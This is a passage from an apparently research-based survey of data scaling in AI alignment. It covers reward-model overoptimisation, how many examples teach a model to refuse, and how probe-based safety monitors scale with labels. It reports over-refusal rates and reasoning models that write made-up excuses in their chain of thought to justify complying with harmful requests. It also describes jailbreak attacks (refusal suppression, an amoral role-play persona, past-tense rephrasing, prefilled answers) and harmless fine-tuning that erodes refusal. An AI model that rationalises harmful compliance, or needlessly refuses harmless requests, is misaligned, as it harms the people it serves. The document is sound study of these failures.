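Aouad and colleagues made that separation and derived the law that Gao's team couldn't fit. If M is the number of comparisons and K the divergence budget, the true gain grows roughly as

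√(min(log M, K))

The derivation treats improving a language model as choosing the best of many random draws. Each possible answer has a true reward, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of all answers is suitable. Someone picks M pairs of answers to compare without knowing which answers are good, and the developer then uses the resulting labels to choose a suitable answer.

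The best of even 10,000 draws from a bell curve is, on average, only about four standard deviations above the mean. The chance that a draw lands more than t standard deviations above the mean shrinks roughly as e^(−t²/2). The best of m draws will be near the height that one draw in m exceeds, where e^(−t²/2) is about 1/m, so t is about √(2 ln m). This formula slightly overstates the true averages, which are 2.5 standard deviations for the best of 100 draws, 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000.

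M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The labels carry no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The developer can do no better than to find the best of the compared answers that suit the prompt, of which there are about 2pM at most. The divergence budget sets a similar limit. Picking the best of n answers uses at most ln n nats, so K nats pay for a choice among roughly e^K answers, and the best of e^K draws is about σ√(2K) above average. Aouad and colleagues prove that no other way of spending the budget can beat that figure. The lower of the two limits applies:

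gain ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

They also show that a developer can come close to this limit by taking √(2M) answers and comparing each with all the others. This uses about M comparisons and produces a complete ranking. Since the logarithm of a square root is half the logarithm, the gain is smaller than the limit by a factor of about √2 at most, and it grows at the same rate. A knockout tournament would find the best answer with far fewer comparisons, but it requires choosing later pairs based on earlier results, which the theory doesn't cover.

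Random labelling errors don't change the shape of the scaling law. Each answer in the ranking is compared with every other, so the errors in its share of wins average out as the number of answers grows. This agrees with Shen and colleagues' finding that reward models tolerate many randomly flipped labels.

The law also implies that the divergence budget should be about ln(pM). A smaller budget wastes some of the information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. If p is 1, so that every answer suits every prompt, the budget should be about 8 nats for 3,000 comparisons and 12.6 for 300,000.

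### A hundred times more comparisons

Suppose a developer increases the number of comparisons, M, from 3,000 to 300,000, with p = 1 and a large enough divergence budget. Then ln M rises from 8.0 to 12.6 and √(ln M) from 2.83 to 3.55, so the attainable gain rises by about 25%. The table continues the calculation, and its last column gives the average share of all answers that are better than the chosen one if the developer ranks √(2M) answers in full and picks the best.

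| Comparisons | √(ln M) | Increase in gain over the row above | Answers ranked in full | Share of answers better than the pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2.83 | – | 77 | 1.3% |
| 300,000 | 3.55 | 25% | 774 | 0.13% |
| 30 million | 4.15 | 17% | 7,745 | 0.013% |
| 3 billion | 4.67 | 13% | 77,459 | 0.0013% |

Doubling the gain that 3,000 comparisons allow would take 3,000 to the fourth power, or 81 trillion.

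In the theory, p stands for how well comparisons on some prompts carry over to others, and nobody has measured it for a real dataset. When p is smaller, adding data brings a larger proportional benefit, because the developer starts with few relevant comparisons. At p = 0.01, ln(pM) rises from 3.4 to 8.0 and the gain increases by about half.

Under Hoffmann's law for pretraining, every hundredfold increase in text divides the part of the loss due to limited data by about 3.6. The square-root-of-log law for preference data has no fixed exponent. The gain from M comparisons grows about as fast as M^0.06 near 3,000 comparisons, but only about as fast as M^0.04 near 300,000.

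These numbers aren't directly comparable, because Hoffmann's exponent describes a shrinking error, while the reward in this theory has no upper limit. The last column of the table is closer to an error rate, and it follows a power law. It falls tenfold for every hundredfold increase in comparisons, which is an exponent of 0.5, better than Hoffmann's. Reward still grows slowly because, under a bell curve, the top 0.1% of answers are only slightly better than the top 1%. So even within this one model, preference data can look more or less efficient than text, depending on the measure.

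### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and had a language model of 4 billion parameters write 600 answers to each, giving 300 separate pairs. For each set-up, they measured ten reward models trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They used each one to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold reward it reached for any number of answers.

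They fitted a + b·f(M) to these peaks with four choices of f. For the 0.6B proxy with error-free labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, log M 99.0%, √M 80.3% and M itself 57.1%. Across all three proxy sizes, √(log M) explained 97% to 99% when the labels had no errors. The results were nearly the same when they replaced best-of-n sampling with a method that makes every answer more or less likely according to its score, as an idealised form of reinforcement learning would.

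They also drew noisy labels from the Bradley-Terry rule, which changed about a third of the labels. The fits fell to around 95% or 96%, and for the 0.6B proxy, log M fit slightly better than √(log M). The two functions are nearly linear functions of each other over this range of M, so ten points are barely enough to distinguish them. The advantage of √(log M) was statistically clear only for the two larger proxies with error-free labels.

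The experiment rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, but neither was likely to fit a curve that visibly flattens. The team didn't test a power law that approaches a ceiling, c − k·M^−b, the natural counterpart of Hoffmann's formula. This curve can also flatten over the range tested, so the experiment doesn't establish that preference data follows a different law from pretraining text. The fits also include a free starting level, a, whose value the paper doesn't state. The experiment therefore hasn't confirmed the 25% in the example, which is a prediction of the theory.

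The team increased M by adding prompts, from two prompts with 600 comparisons to 1,000 prompts with 300,000. The curve therefore shows the combined effect of more comparisons and more varied prompts. A developer who collected more pairs on the same prompts would probably see less improvement. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found that reward models for mathematics did better when trained on more questions than on more solutions per question, using datasets of the same size.

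The gold model is itself an imperfect reward model. In Gao's riddle, it scored a muddled answer about potholes higher (0.55) than the sponge answer (0.48). An experiment of this kind measures how well a proxy learns to imitate the gold model, not how far the gold model differs from what people want. The team also chose the stopping point by looking at the gold reward. A developer would have to find it with fresh human judgements, and might stop too early or too late.

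Finally, the law describes average reward, which can rise while a few answers remain terrible, and the prompts were ordinary chat requests rather than safety tests. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use a similar model to study disasters. They argue that preventing disasters in a very capable system with a fixed objective based on outcomes would take an impractical amount of information about what people want.

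### When developers train the language model

Unlike Aouad and colleagues, Hou and colleagues updated a language model's parameters, in one of the broader studies of how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) scales. More training data helped the reward model pick better answers, and performance rose almost linearly as the team added questions. But much of that benefit did not carry over to the language model trained with the reward model. PPO raised a 9B language model's average on five tests of reasoning and knowledge from 50.7 to 52.3 with a 9B reward model, and to 53.5 with a 32B one.

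The team also collected over 200,000 prompts to train the language model. These had no preference labels because the reward model scored the responses. Results in mathematics and coding improved quickly and then levelled off, while the reward kept rising. Hou and colleagues concluded that RLHF scales less well than either pretraining or supervised fine-tuning. They suspect that this is partly due to errors in the reward model. If so, more training against the same reward model can't help much. Extra prompts can even reduce performance, which dropped noticeably in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) when the researchers increased the newly collected training data from 10% to 20% or 50%.

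Collecting new comparisons as the language model changes may help more, because a reward model trained on the original model's answers has no examples of the kinds of answer that optimisation produces. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model each time, the final gold score should be βd ln k higher than with a single round. The gain is again logarithmic, this time in the number of rounds, and the estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

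Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested iterated RLHF with small models and a 7B gold model. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences on 1,000 prompts, using answers from the latest language model. Overoptimisation decreased each round but never quite disappeared, and for most methods the gains tailed off after the third round. Training the reward model on the combined data from every round worked far better than training it on only the latest round's data or on a sample of that size drawn from all rounds.

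## How many examples does it take to teach a model to refuse?

A few hundred examples are enough to teach a language model to refuse most plainly worded harmful requests, and 50 were enough in one experiment. Teaching it to refuse disguised requests takes more, often thousands, and can also make it refuse harmless questions. Further training on harmless text can easily undo much of what the model learned about refusing.

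### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The case for small datasets goes back to LIMA, a 2023 project that fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter language model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. LIMA proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people.

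In one of their small tests, the model trained on 994 of the examples and then struggled when a prompt specified the structure of the answer. The team added six examples with such requirements, and answers to a few test prompts improved greatly. The model could now write a marketing plan for a coffee shop under five given headings, although the training data contained no marketing plans. Six examples can't have taught it much about marketing, so it must have learned that earlier.

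The hypothesis could plausibly apply to refusal too. Pretraining data includes many descriptions of poisoning and fraud, along with the laws against them. If it does apply, fine-tuning doesn't need to teach the model what is harmful, only to connect what it has already learned to refusing, so a small set of examples should be enough.

### From a few hundred examples to 50

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary instructions and answers, plus between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. The safety examples began as questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers. The researchers had GPT-3.5 turn these into instructions and write safe replies, mostly refusals, and then reviewed the replies by hand.

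With no safety examples, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions the team read. Its answers became less harmful with only 100 safety examples and much less harmful with 500 to 1,000, or about 2% to 5% of the training mix. Scores on three standard question-answering tests hardly changed. The team measured harmfulness mainly with a reward model that scores answers from 0 to 4, so these reductions are measured in average scores rather than violation rates.

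Adding more examples also made the model prone to over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. With 2,000 examples, it responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill weeds.

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) reused part of the same collection and fine-tuned four pretrained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. The models complied with 0% to 6% of direct harmful requests, depending on the model, the test and the style of refusal. With 2,048 safety examples, the range was 0% to 4%. Eight times as many safety examples made little difference because the models had little room left to improve on these tests.

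Kim and Kim fine-tuned the pretrained version of Mistral 7B on 256 safety examples that each gave a refusal followed by reasons. The resulting model complied with at most 1% of the harmful requests on the two tests, while the developer's chat version complied with 69% on one and 78% on the other.

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) reports the smallest number, 50 safety examples. It studies reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Chat models often stop refusing after they are trained on mathematics, science or code. In many cases the model writes that a request is harmful and then adds a made-up excuse for the user, such as that someone who wants to steal credit card details from a shop is testing its security. One model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 1,000 science and mathematics problems, had a violation rate of 80.2% on direct harmful requests.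 When Yong and Bach repeated the training with 50 safety examples mixed in, the rate was 4.9%, and the model did as well as before on tests of mathematics and science.

The 50 examples were a random sample from STAR-1, a set of 1,000 safety examples whose answers reason from written safety policies. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, training on the 50 examples gave a violation rate of 8.1% and training on all of STAR-1 gave 7.8%, so the other 950 examples lowered the violation rate by only 0.3 percentage points.

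But it took 50 examples to preserve refusal, and teaching it may take far more. Before the reasoning training, the 7-billion-parameter model complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests because its developer had already trained it to refuse. Kim and Kim's 256 examples are better evidence about teaching refusal from scratch, since their models had only been pretrained.

### Recognising harm and acting on it

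The usual explanation for these small numbers is that a model learns to recognise harmful requests during pretraining, so fine-tuning only has to link that recognition to declining.

Bianchi and colleagues found signs of this in a model trained without safety examples. When they asked about a hateful claim with a question beginning "Do you think that", the model usually gave a safe answer that rejected the claim. When they told it to write an argument for the same claim, it wrote one. The model could apparently identify the claim as objectionable, but this did not affect how it responded to instructions.

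Reasoning models show the same gap more clearly. The models Yong and Bach studied complied with 60% to 95% of direct harmful requests, but when asked to classify the same requests, they correctly labeled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. In more than 85% of the cases where a model reasoned its way into complying, it had already written in its chain of thought that the request was harmful or illegal.

About 37% of the safe outputs from the model retrained on the 50 safety examples still contained an excuse in the chain of thought, but the model refused anyway. We would expect this if the examples had strengthened the link to refusal and left the rest of the model's reasoning mostly unchanged.

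This evidence supports the second half of the explanation better than the first. Yong and Bach's models all started as chat models with some safety training, so they may have learned to recognise harm from that training instead of in pretraining. Bianchi's and Kim's experiments are more informative because they started with models that had only been pretrained. But other companies' chat models generated much of the ordinary fine-tuning data, which could have passed on a little of their caution.

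### How much information does fine-tuning add?

The superficial alignment hypothesis is hard to test as LIMA's makers stated it, because "knowledge" and "format" have no agreed definitions. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a quantity in bits. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a chosen score on it. The program may also have access to a language model:

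C(T, s | M) = length of the shortest program that scores at least s on task T, given model M

If a task needs a very long program without the model but a short one with it, the model must already contain most of the information the task requires. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that this is true of pretrained models for many useful tasks.

No method can find the shortest program in general, so the team looked for short ones, which give an upper limit on the complexity. Some contained a prompt, while others contained a small set of extra parameters or compressed training examples with code to fine-tune the model on them. On school mathematics problems, a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters to 72.2% accuracy. Without such a program, none of the three pretrained models in the study scored above 29.6%. Raising the score by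 another six points, to 78.4%, took a program of about 151 kilobytes, nearly 280 times as large.

Under this definition, a task can be simple at a score of 72% and far more complex at 80%, so "a few examples are enough" has no clear meaning without a specified score.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, but not refusal. A demanding test of refusal must include harmless requests that the model should answer, as well as harmful ones. If every request were harmful, a program of a few dozen bytes that always replies "I can't help with that" would score 100% without using a language model. A low violation rate after 50 or 256 examples is therefore incomplete evidence without the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests.

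### More refusals, more over-refusal

Kim and Kim divided each safety answer into a refusal statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that", and the reasons for it. They trained separate models on the statements alone, the reasons alone and both together, then tested them on two sets of harmless questions worded like harmful ones. The table gives the share of these questions that each model answered properly after training with 256 and with 2,048 safety examples.

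| Pretrained model | Refusal only | Refusal and reasons | Reasons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% → 18% | 40% → 34% | 65% → 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 55% → 43% | 52% → 48% | 76% → 66% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54% → 39% | 48% → 43% | 68% → 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 42% → 19% | 47% → 37% | 71% → 56% |

In eleven of the twelve comparisons, using eight times as much safety data increased over-refusal. The increase was largest for the Llama model trained on bare refusals, which refused more than four out of five harmless questions at 2,048 examples. Violation rates on direct requests had been close to zero from the start, so the extra data in effect pushed the models toward refusing everything.

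A model trained only on reasons still refuses harmful requests, but by explaining what is wrong with them. Kim and Kim's Llama model trained this way said that blowing up a house is illegal and dangerous, but gave instructions when asked how to blow up a balloon. The version trained on refusals with reasons declined both requests. Kim and Kim argue that repeating a stock apology across hundreds of examples teaches the model to react to individual words that often appear in harmful requests, such as "kill" or "blow up".

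Small changes to the examples affected the model as much as large changes in their number. With 256 examples, the Llama model answered 39% of the harmless questions on one test when the apology came at the start of each example answer, and 60% when it came at the end. It answered 80% when the reasons for refusing named the requested act, such as counterfeiting, compared with 66% when they referred only to "this kind of behavior". With the specific reasons, the model also complied with slightly more harmful requests, 4% to 5% instead of 2% to 3%.

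Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, which went through much longer training, answered 83% of the harmless questions, more than any model in the table. It complied with 7% and 4% of the requests on the two harmful tests. Its advantage over the small-data models is that it is better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, not that it refuses harmful ones more often.

### Style levels off but skills keep improving

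Judging what a request is really for may be more like reasoning than style. If so, the superficial alignment hypothesis is a poor guide to how much data a model needs to learn it, because performance on reasoning doesn't level off after a few examples.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on growing sets of examples, up to 10,000 for some tasks. The tasks were school mathematics, coding, following instructions and answering questions that take more than one step. In each case, accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as

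P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant fitted to each curve. This is a power law in accuracy, not in error, so its exponent isn't comparable with Hoffmann's, but it does mean that the later examples went on helping.

To find out what the models were learning, Raghavendra and colleagues sorted the models' wrong answers by type. They had trained the models to break a problem into smaller questions and to set out the answer in a fixed way. Mistakes in this format had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Mistakes in reasoning kept declining as the training data grew to the full dataset, and they accounted for nearly all of the change in total errors.

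They also compared a model trained on 1,000 examples from LIMA with one trained on 1,000 mathematics examples. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of the test problems, and the mathematics model solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA model's answers on 84.4% of the problems and the mathematics model's on 0.24%. Judging answers by style can therefore make fine-tuning seem complete when the model still gets most answers wrong.

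Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't see these results as a refutation because, in their terms, a higher target score requires more information. A model can therefore learn the basics of a task from a few examples and need thousands more to do it well. For refusal, the basics may be turning down direct requests. To learn whether more data keeps helping after that, researchers need tests that a model doesn't pass immediately.

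### From 100 preference pairs to 63,094

In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) ran such a test. They used DPO to train a Qwen chat model with 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 100 to 63,094 preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, the safety dataset that Shen and colleagues used for reward models.

DPO applies the Bradley-Terry rule directly to the language model. In place of a reward model's score, it uses

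score(answer) = β × ln(P_new(answer) / P_original(answer))

where P_new and P_original are the probabilities that the model gives to the answer during training and before it, and β is a constant, here 0.1. The model therefore learns from the contrast between the chosen answer and the rejected one. If one is a refusal and the other a set of harmful instructions, the contrast is about safety. If both are harmful, training still makes one of them more likely relative to the other.

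For this reason, Guan and colleagues also built a filtered set of 5,406 pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe answer. They tested every model on about 313 harmful requests using refusal suppression, an attack that tells the model not to use the usual refusal phrases. Without DPO, the model's violation rate under this attack was 34.9%.

| Preference pairs | Violation rate, full dataset | Violation rate, filtered pairs |
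|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.6% | 33.9% |
| 500 | 33.3% | 28.8% |
| 1,000 | 31.4% | 24.0% |
| 2,000 | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| 5,000 (filtered: 5,406) | 25.0% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 19.8% | – |
| 20,000 | 16.3% | – |
| 40,000 | 12.2% | – |
| 63,094 | 9.9% | – |

On the full dataset, the first few hundred pairs barely changed the violation rate. From 1,000 pairs upward, the rate fell by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in data. If this trend continued, the rate would reach zero at around 420,000 pairs.

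A single power law fits the points less well because the rate fell with an exponent of about 0.20 between 1,000 and 10,000 pairs and about 0.38 between 10,000 and 63,094. Hoffmann's exponent of 0.28 for pretraining text falls between these, but the comparison is only suggestive because each point above 200 pairs comes from one training run on one small model, and nobody knows what floor to subtract.

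The filtered pairs worked far better. With 5,406 of them, the model gave a harmful answer to one request out of 313. With the full dataset, which was more than eleven times larger, it gave about 31 harmful answers. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the filtered pairs brought the violation rate under this attack to zero, while the full dataset left it at 12.5%. As with Skywork's reward models, the harm from bad pairs can outweigh the benefit of having more data.

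Part of the curve may reflect the amount of training more than the amount of data. The model saw each pair twice, and each update to its parameters used a batch of up to 256 pairs, so 100 pairs gave about two updates, compared with nearly 500 for the full dataset. Repeating the smaller sets many more times might produce an effect with far fewer pairs. The small number of updates may also help explain why a few hundred pairs had so little effect here, even though a few hundred examples had a large effect in supervised fine-tuning. But the number of updates can't explain the gap between filtered and unfiltered sets of the same size.

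The model with the 0.3% violation rate also refused 69.2% of harmless questions that sounded harmful, up from 47.6% before DPO, which makes its low violation rate less impressive. The Llama model's over-refusal rate fell slightly, from 10.8% to 8.8%, so a model can resist this attack almost perfectly without refusing most harmless questions that sound harmful.

Meta had tested even more safety data in 2023 on its Llama 2 models. It kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed, raised the number of safety examples in steps from zero to about 100,000, and used a reward model to score the safety of the answers. The average safety score rose, and very unsafe answers became rarer. The second effect is important because a model's worst answers can keep getting rarer after its typical answer has stopped improving. Average helpfulness stayed about the same, although the models became more cautious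 with borderline questions.

### Direct requests and disguised ones

Studies that favour small datasets mostly used different tests from those that favour large ones. Bianchi and colleagues tested only direct requests and expected skilled attackers to still get past their models. Kim and Kim also used direct requests in their sweep from 256 to 2,048 examples, while Guan's sweep used an attack throughout. In studies that report both kinds of test, the same model's results differ greatly between them.

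| Model | Safety data | Violation rate, direct requests | Violation rate, harder tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, reasoning | None added | 81.7% | 94.1% |
| Llama 8B, reasoning | 50 examples | 8.1% | 24.6% |
| Llama 8B, reasoning | 1,000 examples | 7.8% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 256 refusals with reasons | 2% | 21% |
| Mistral 7B | 256 refusals with reasons | 0% to 1% | 16% |
| Qwen 1.5B | None added | 6.1% | 34.9% |
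| Qwen 1.5B | 5,406 filtered pairs | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The first three rows come from Yong and Bach, whose harder test was WildJailbreak, a collection of requests disguised with thousands of different tactics. The next two come from Kim and Kim, whose harder-test result is an average over four tougher collections. The last two come from Guan, whose harder test was refusal suppression.

The models trained on 50 to 1,000 examples had violation rates of 8% or less on direct requests, but 16% to 25% on the harder tests. For the Llama reasoning model, increasing the number of examples from 50 to 1,000 lowered the violation rate on the harder tests by only three percentage points. All 1,000 examples use undisguised requests, and Yong and Bach concluded that safety training needs disguised ones too. So the type of request in the data may matter as much as the number of examples.

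Other attacks gave similar results. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with 50 safety examples had a violation rate of 4.9% on direct requests. The rate rose to 16.8% when Yong and Bach rephrased the same requests in the past tense, and to 14.6% when they wrote the start of the model's answer. Without the safety examples, the rates under both attacks were around 90%. None of the safety examples resembled these attacks, so some of the training carried over to them.

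The last row of the table covers only one fixed attack, so it doesn't prove that several thousand good pairs solve the problem. Guan and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt their prompts to the model. The studies also define violations differently. Yong and Bach counted any answer that gave at least one useful detail or some vague guidance, while Guan and colleagues counted only answers with information that someone could use. Comparing the two columns within a row is therefore more reliable than comparing results across studies.

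### How harmless training undoes refusal

A model that has learned to refuse doesn't always keep refusing. Developers often fine-tune a finished model again, for example to make it better at a company's own tasks, usually on data that has nothing to do with safety.

Guan and colleagues imitated this with three models trained with DPO on the 5,406 filtered pairs. They fine-tuned each model on 20,000 ordinary instructions and answers in a single pass, then repeated the safety tests. They used direct requests, refusal suppression and a role-play attack called AIM, in which the model is told to speak as a character without morals.

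| Model after DPO | Direct requests | Refusal suppression | Role-play attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.0% → 8.0% | 0.3% → 17.0% | 1.3% → 41.0% |
| Llama 8B | 1.0% → 1.9% | 0.0% → 14.7% | 0.0% → 2.9% |
| Qwen 14B | 0.3% → 1.0% | 4.8% → 13.1% | 6.7% → 86.9% |
| Average | 0.4% → 3.6% | 1.7% → 14.9% | 2.7% → 43.6% |

Fine-tuning on 20,000 harmless examples raised the average violation rate under the role-play attack from 2.7% to 43.6%. The three models had averaged 41.1% before DPO on the safety pairs, so the fine-tuning erased all of DPO's improvement against this attack. The safety pairs still helped, since models without DPO reached 73.5% after the same fine-tuning. Against refusal suppression, the models kept about half of their improvement from DPO.

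The models behind these averages differed widely. The Llama model largely resisted the role-play attack, which is well known, while the larger Qwen model ended up complying with 87% of requests under it. On direct requests, the Qwen model's compliance rose from 0.3% to only 1.0%, so a developer who tested only those would have found nothing wrong.

Over-refusal also fell, from 27.7% to 17.5% on average. The models had apparently become more willing to comply with all requests, harmful or not. The superficial alignment hypothesis suggests that refusal depends on a thin link between recognising harm and declining. If so, it makes sense that the link would be as easy to weaken as it was to create.

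Reasoning training can damage a model's refusal behavior with even less data and without any attack. Yong and Bach found this with 1,000 science and mathematics problems, and adding 50 safety examples to the training mix prevented nearly all of the damage. Guan and colleagues included no safety data in their second round of training, so their results show what happens when a developer takes no precautions.

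A small, roughly constant number of examples can also implant an unwanted behaviour in a model, however large the rest of the dataset is.

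## How many labelled examples does a safety monitor need?

To reach the same accuracy, one safety monitor may need fewer than a thousand labelled examples and another more than a hundred thousand. The number depends on what the monitor has to detect and on the language model it reads. Past a certain point, adding labels hardly improves accuracy, but using a more capable language model still does.

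### Reading a model's activations

Each layer of a language model turns every token of a text into a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score for how likely the text is to be harmful. Training on labelled examples sets the probe's weights and leaves the language model unchanged.

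Probes add little computation because they use activations the language model already computes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on all 46 layers of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate monitor with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token.

Probes also give a cleaner scaling curve than refusal training. Researchers can keep the language model fixed, retrain the probe on any number of labels, and track one measure of error from 32 labels to a million. In refusal training, the violation rate on direct requests soon nears zero, and it can fall just because the model declines everything.

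That measure is based on AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one. Suppose a monitor gives three harmful messages scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless ones 0.5 and 0.2. It scores the harmful message higher in five of the six possible harmful-harmless pairs, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does flagging everything by giving every message the same high score.

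In their study of probes, Wu and Wei define the error as 1 − AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a perfect monitor. If the scores of harmful and harmless texts follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an error of 0.10 catches only about 30% of harmful texts when it flags 1% of harmless ones. With an error of 0.05, it catches half.

### Six datasets of minimal pairs

Wu and Wei first tried 26 public safety datasets and found them too easy or too small. On 14 of them, they could test a classifier that looked only at which words and word pairs a text contained, and its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. On half of those 14, a probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 with 32 labels, which left little room to observe how performance scales with more labels.

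They therefore built six datasets from minimal pairs, which are pairs of examples that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one pair, the harmful request asks which home printer makes passable twenty pound notes, and the harmless one asks the same about stage money. Each dataset has up to a million training labels and a separate test set of 36,000 examples.

They trained probes on 20 base models (models that had only been pretrained) from five families. One probe design reads a single layer at the last token. The other, from Cunningham and colleagues, reads every layer at every token. The table gives the number of labels this all-layer probe needed to reach an error of 0.10 on two Qwen2.5 models.

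| Dataset | What the label records | Labels needed, 7B model | Labels needed, 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | Whether a request is harmful | 920 | 120 |
| Sycophancy | Whether the assistant agrees with a false claim | 3,000 | 780 |
| Prompt injection | Whether an instruction hidden in data, such as an email, is harmful | 8,200 | 1,300 |
| Policy violation | Whether a text breaks a given rule | 220,000 | 88,000 |
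| Truth | Whether a factual statement is false | Not reached with a million | 2,900 |
| Jailbreak | Whether a request inside jailbreak text is harmful | Not reached with a million | 20,000 |

The jailbreak dataset mostly reuses the general harm requests, but surrounds them with text that pushes a model to comply or rewrites them in a simple code. On the 7B model, the probe needed 330 labels to reach an error of 0.15 on the plain requests and 61,000 on the disguised ones. Refusal training showed a similar gap, so safety training seems to need much of its data to handle disguised requests.

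### A law for model size and a law for labels

Wu and Wei derived their laws from the seven Qwen2.5 models, using the all-layer probe and the truth dataset. With a million labels, the error followed a power law in model size:

E(N) = 0.15 × N^−0.22

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of model size lowers the error by about 14%. This is the floor for a model of that size, and the second law describes how the error approaches it as the number of labels D grows:

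E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N), with B = 3,400

The fraction B / (B + D√N) is the share of the gap between guessing and the floor that is still left to close. It is 1 with no labels, one half when D√N equals B, and close to zero when D is large. Because D is multiplied by √N, a larger model gets near its floor with fewer labels.

For a 7B model, the error floor is 0.15 × 7^−0.22, or 0.098, which is 0.402 below the 0.5 error of random guessing. With 1,000 labels, D√N is about 2,650, so 3,400/6,050, or 56%, of that gap remains. The error is then 0.098 + 0.56 × 0.402, or about 0.32. With 10,000 labels, 11% of the gap remains and the error is 0.14. The table extends the calculation to other sizes.

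| Labels | 0.5B model | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.444 | 0.324 | 0.185 |
| 10,000 | 0.280 | 0.144 | 0.076 |
| 100,000 | 0.190 | 0.103 | 0.060 |
| 1 million | 0.176 | 0.098 | 0.059 |
| Floor | 0.175 | 0.098 | 0.059 |

For the 7B model, increasing the number of labels from 10,000 to 100,000 removes nearly 90% of the error above the floor. Once D√N is well above B, this part of the error falls almost in proportion to 1/D, a power law with an exponent of 1. In Hoffmann's pretraining law, where the data exponent is 0.28 to 0.37, ten times more text only about halves the reducible part of the loss.

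The exponent of 1 is partly an assumption. Wu and Wei also tried a version in which the fraction has an adjustable steepness, which becomes the exponent when D is large. For the all-layer probe, the fitted steepness was between 0.8 and 1.02 on truth, depending on the model family, but 1.33 on sycophancy, 0.42 on general harm and 0.37 on prompt injection. On general harm and prompt injection, the typical misfit was about a third of what it was with the exponent fixed at 1. So on some tasks a monitor improves much faster with more safety labels than a language model does with more pretraining text, and on others it improves at a similar rate.

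The constants also vary across the five families. Doubling the model size multiplies the floor on truth by between 0.76 and 0.93, and B ranges from 400 to 3,400. The formula fits only approximately, even for the models it was fitted to. It predicts that the 7B model needs about 8,600 labels to reach an error of 0.15, but the real probe needed 16,000. It also predicts that an error of 0.10 is just achievable, but the real probe never reached it.

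Which probe is more accurate depends on the number of labels. On the 7B model, the last-token probe (3,584 weights) was more accurate with few labels, and the all-layer probe (100,352 weights) was more accurate with many. For the 32B model on truth, Wu and Wei predicted from smaller models that the larger probe would overtake the smaller one at 9,300 labels, and it did so at 9,100.

### Why labels stop helping

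Labelled examples are used to set how a probe weighs a language model's activations, but they can't add information that the activations lack. If the model never learned whether someone served in the army or the marines, no choice of weights will recover the answer. A larger model has usually learned more facts and finer distinctions, so its activations contain more information that a probe can use.

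Two of Wu and Wei's other experiments support this explanation. Replacing the simple last-token probe with a small neural network on the same layer did not reduce the error, so the floor isn't just a result of the probe's simplicity. They also trained probes on Olmo 3 7B at different points in its pretraining, using a million truth labels each time. The error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.111 for the released base model. More capability data had therefore lowered the safety monitor's floor, with the model's size and the number of safety labels unchanged.

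Larger models keep lowering the floor, but slowly. At an exponent of 0.22, halving it takes a model about 23 times as large. Wu and Wei found little sign of error that no model could remove. When they fitted formulas with a term for such error, the term was zero on five of the six tasks and at most 0.002 on the other.

### More labels or a larger model?

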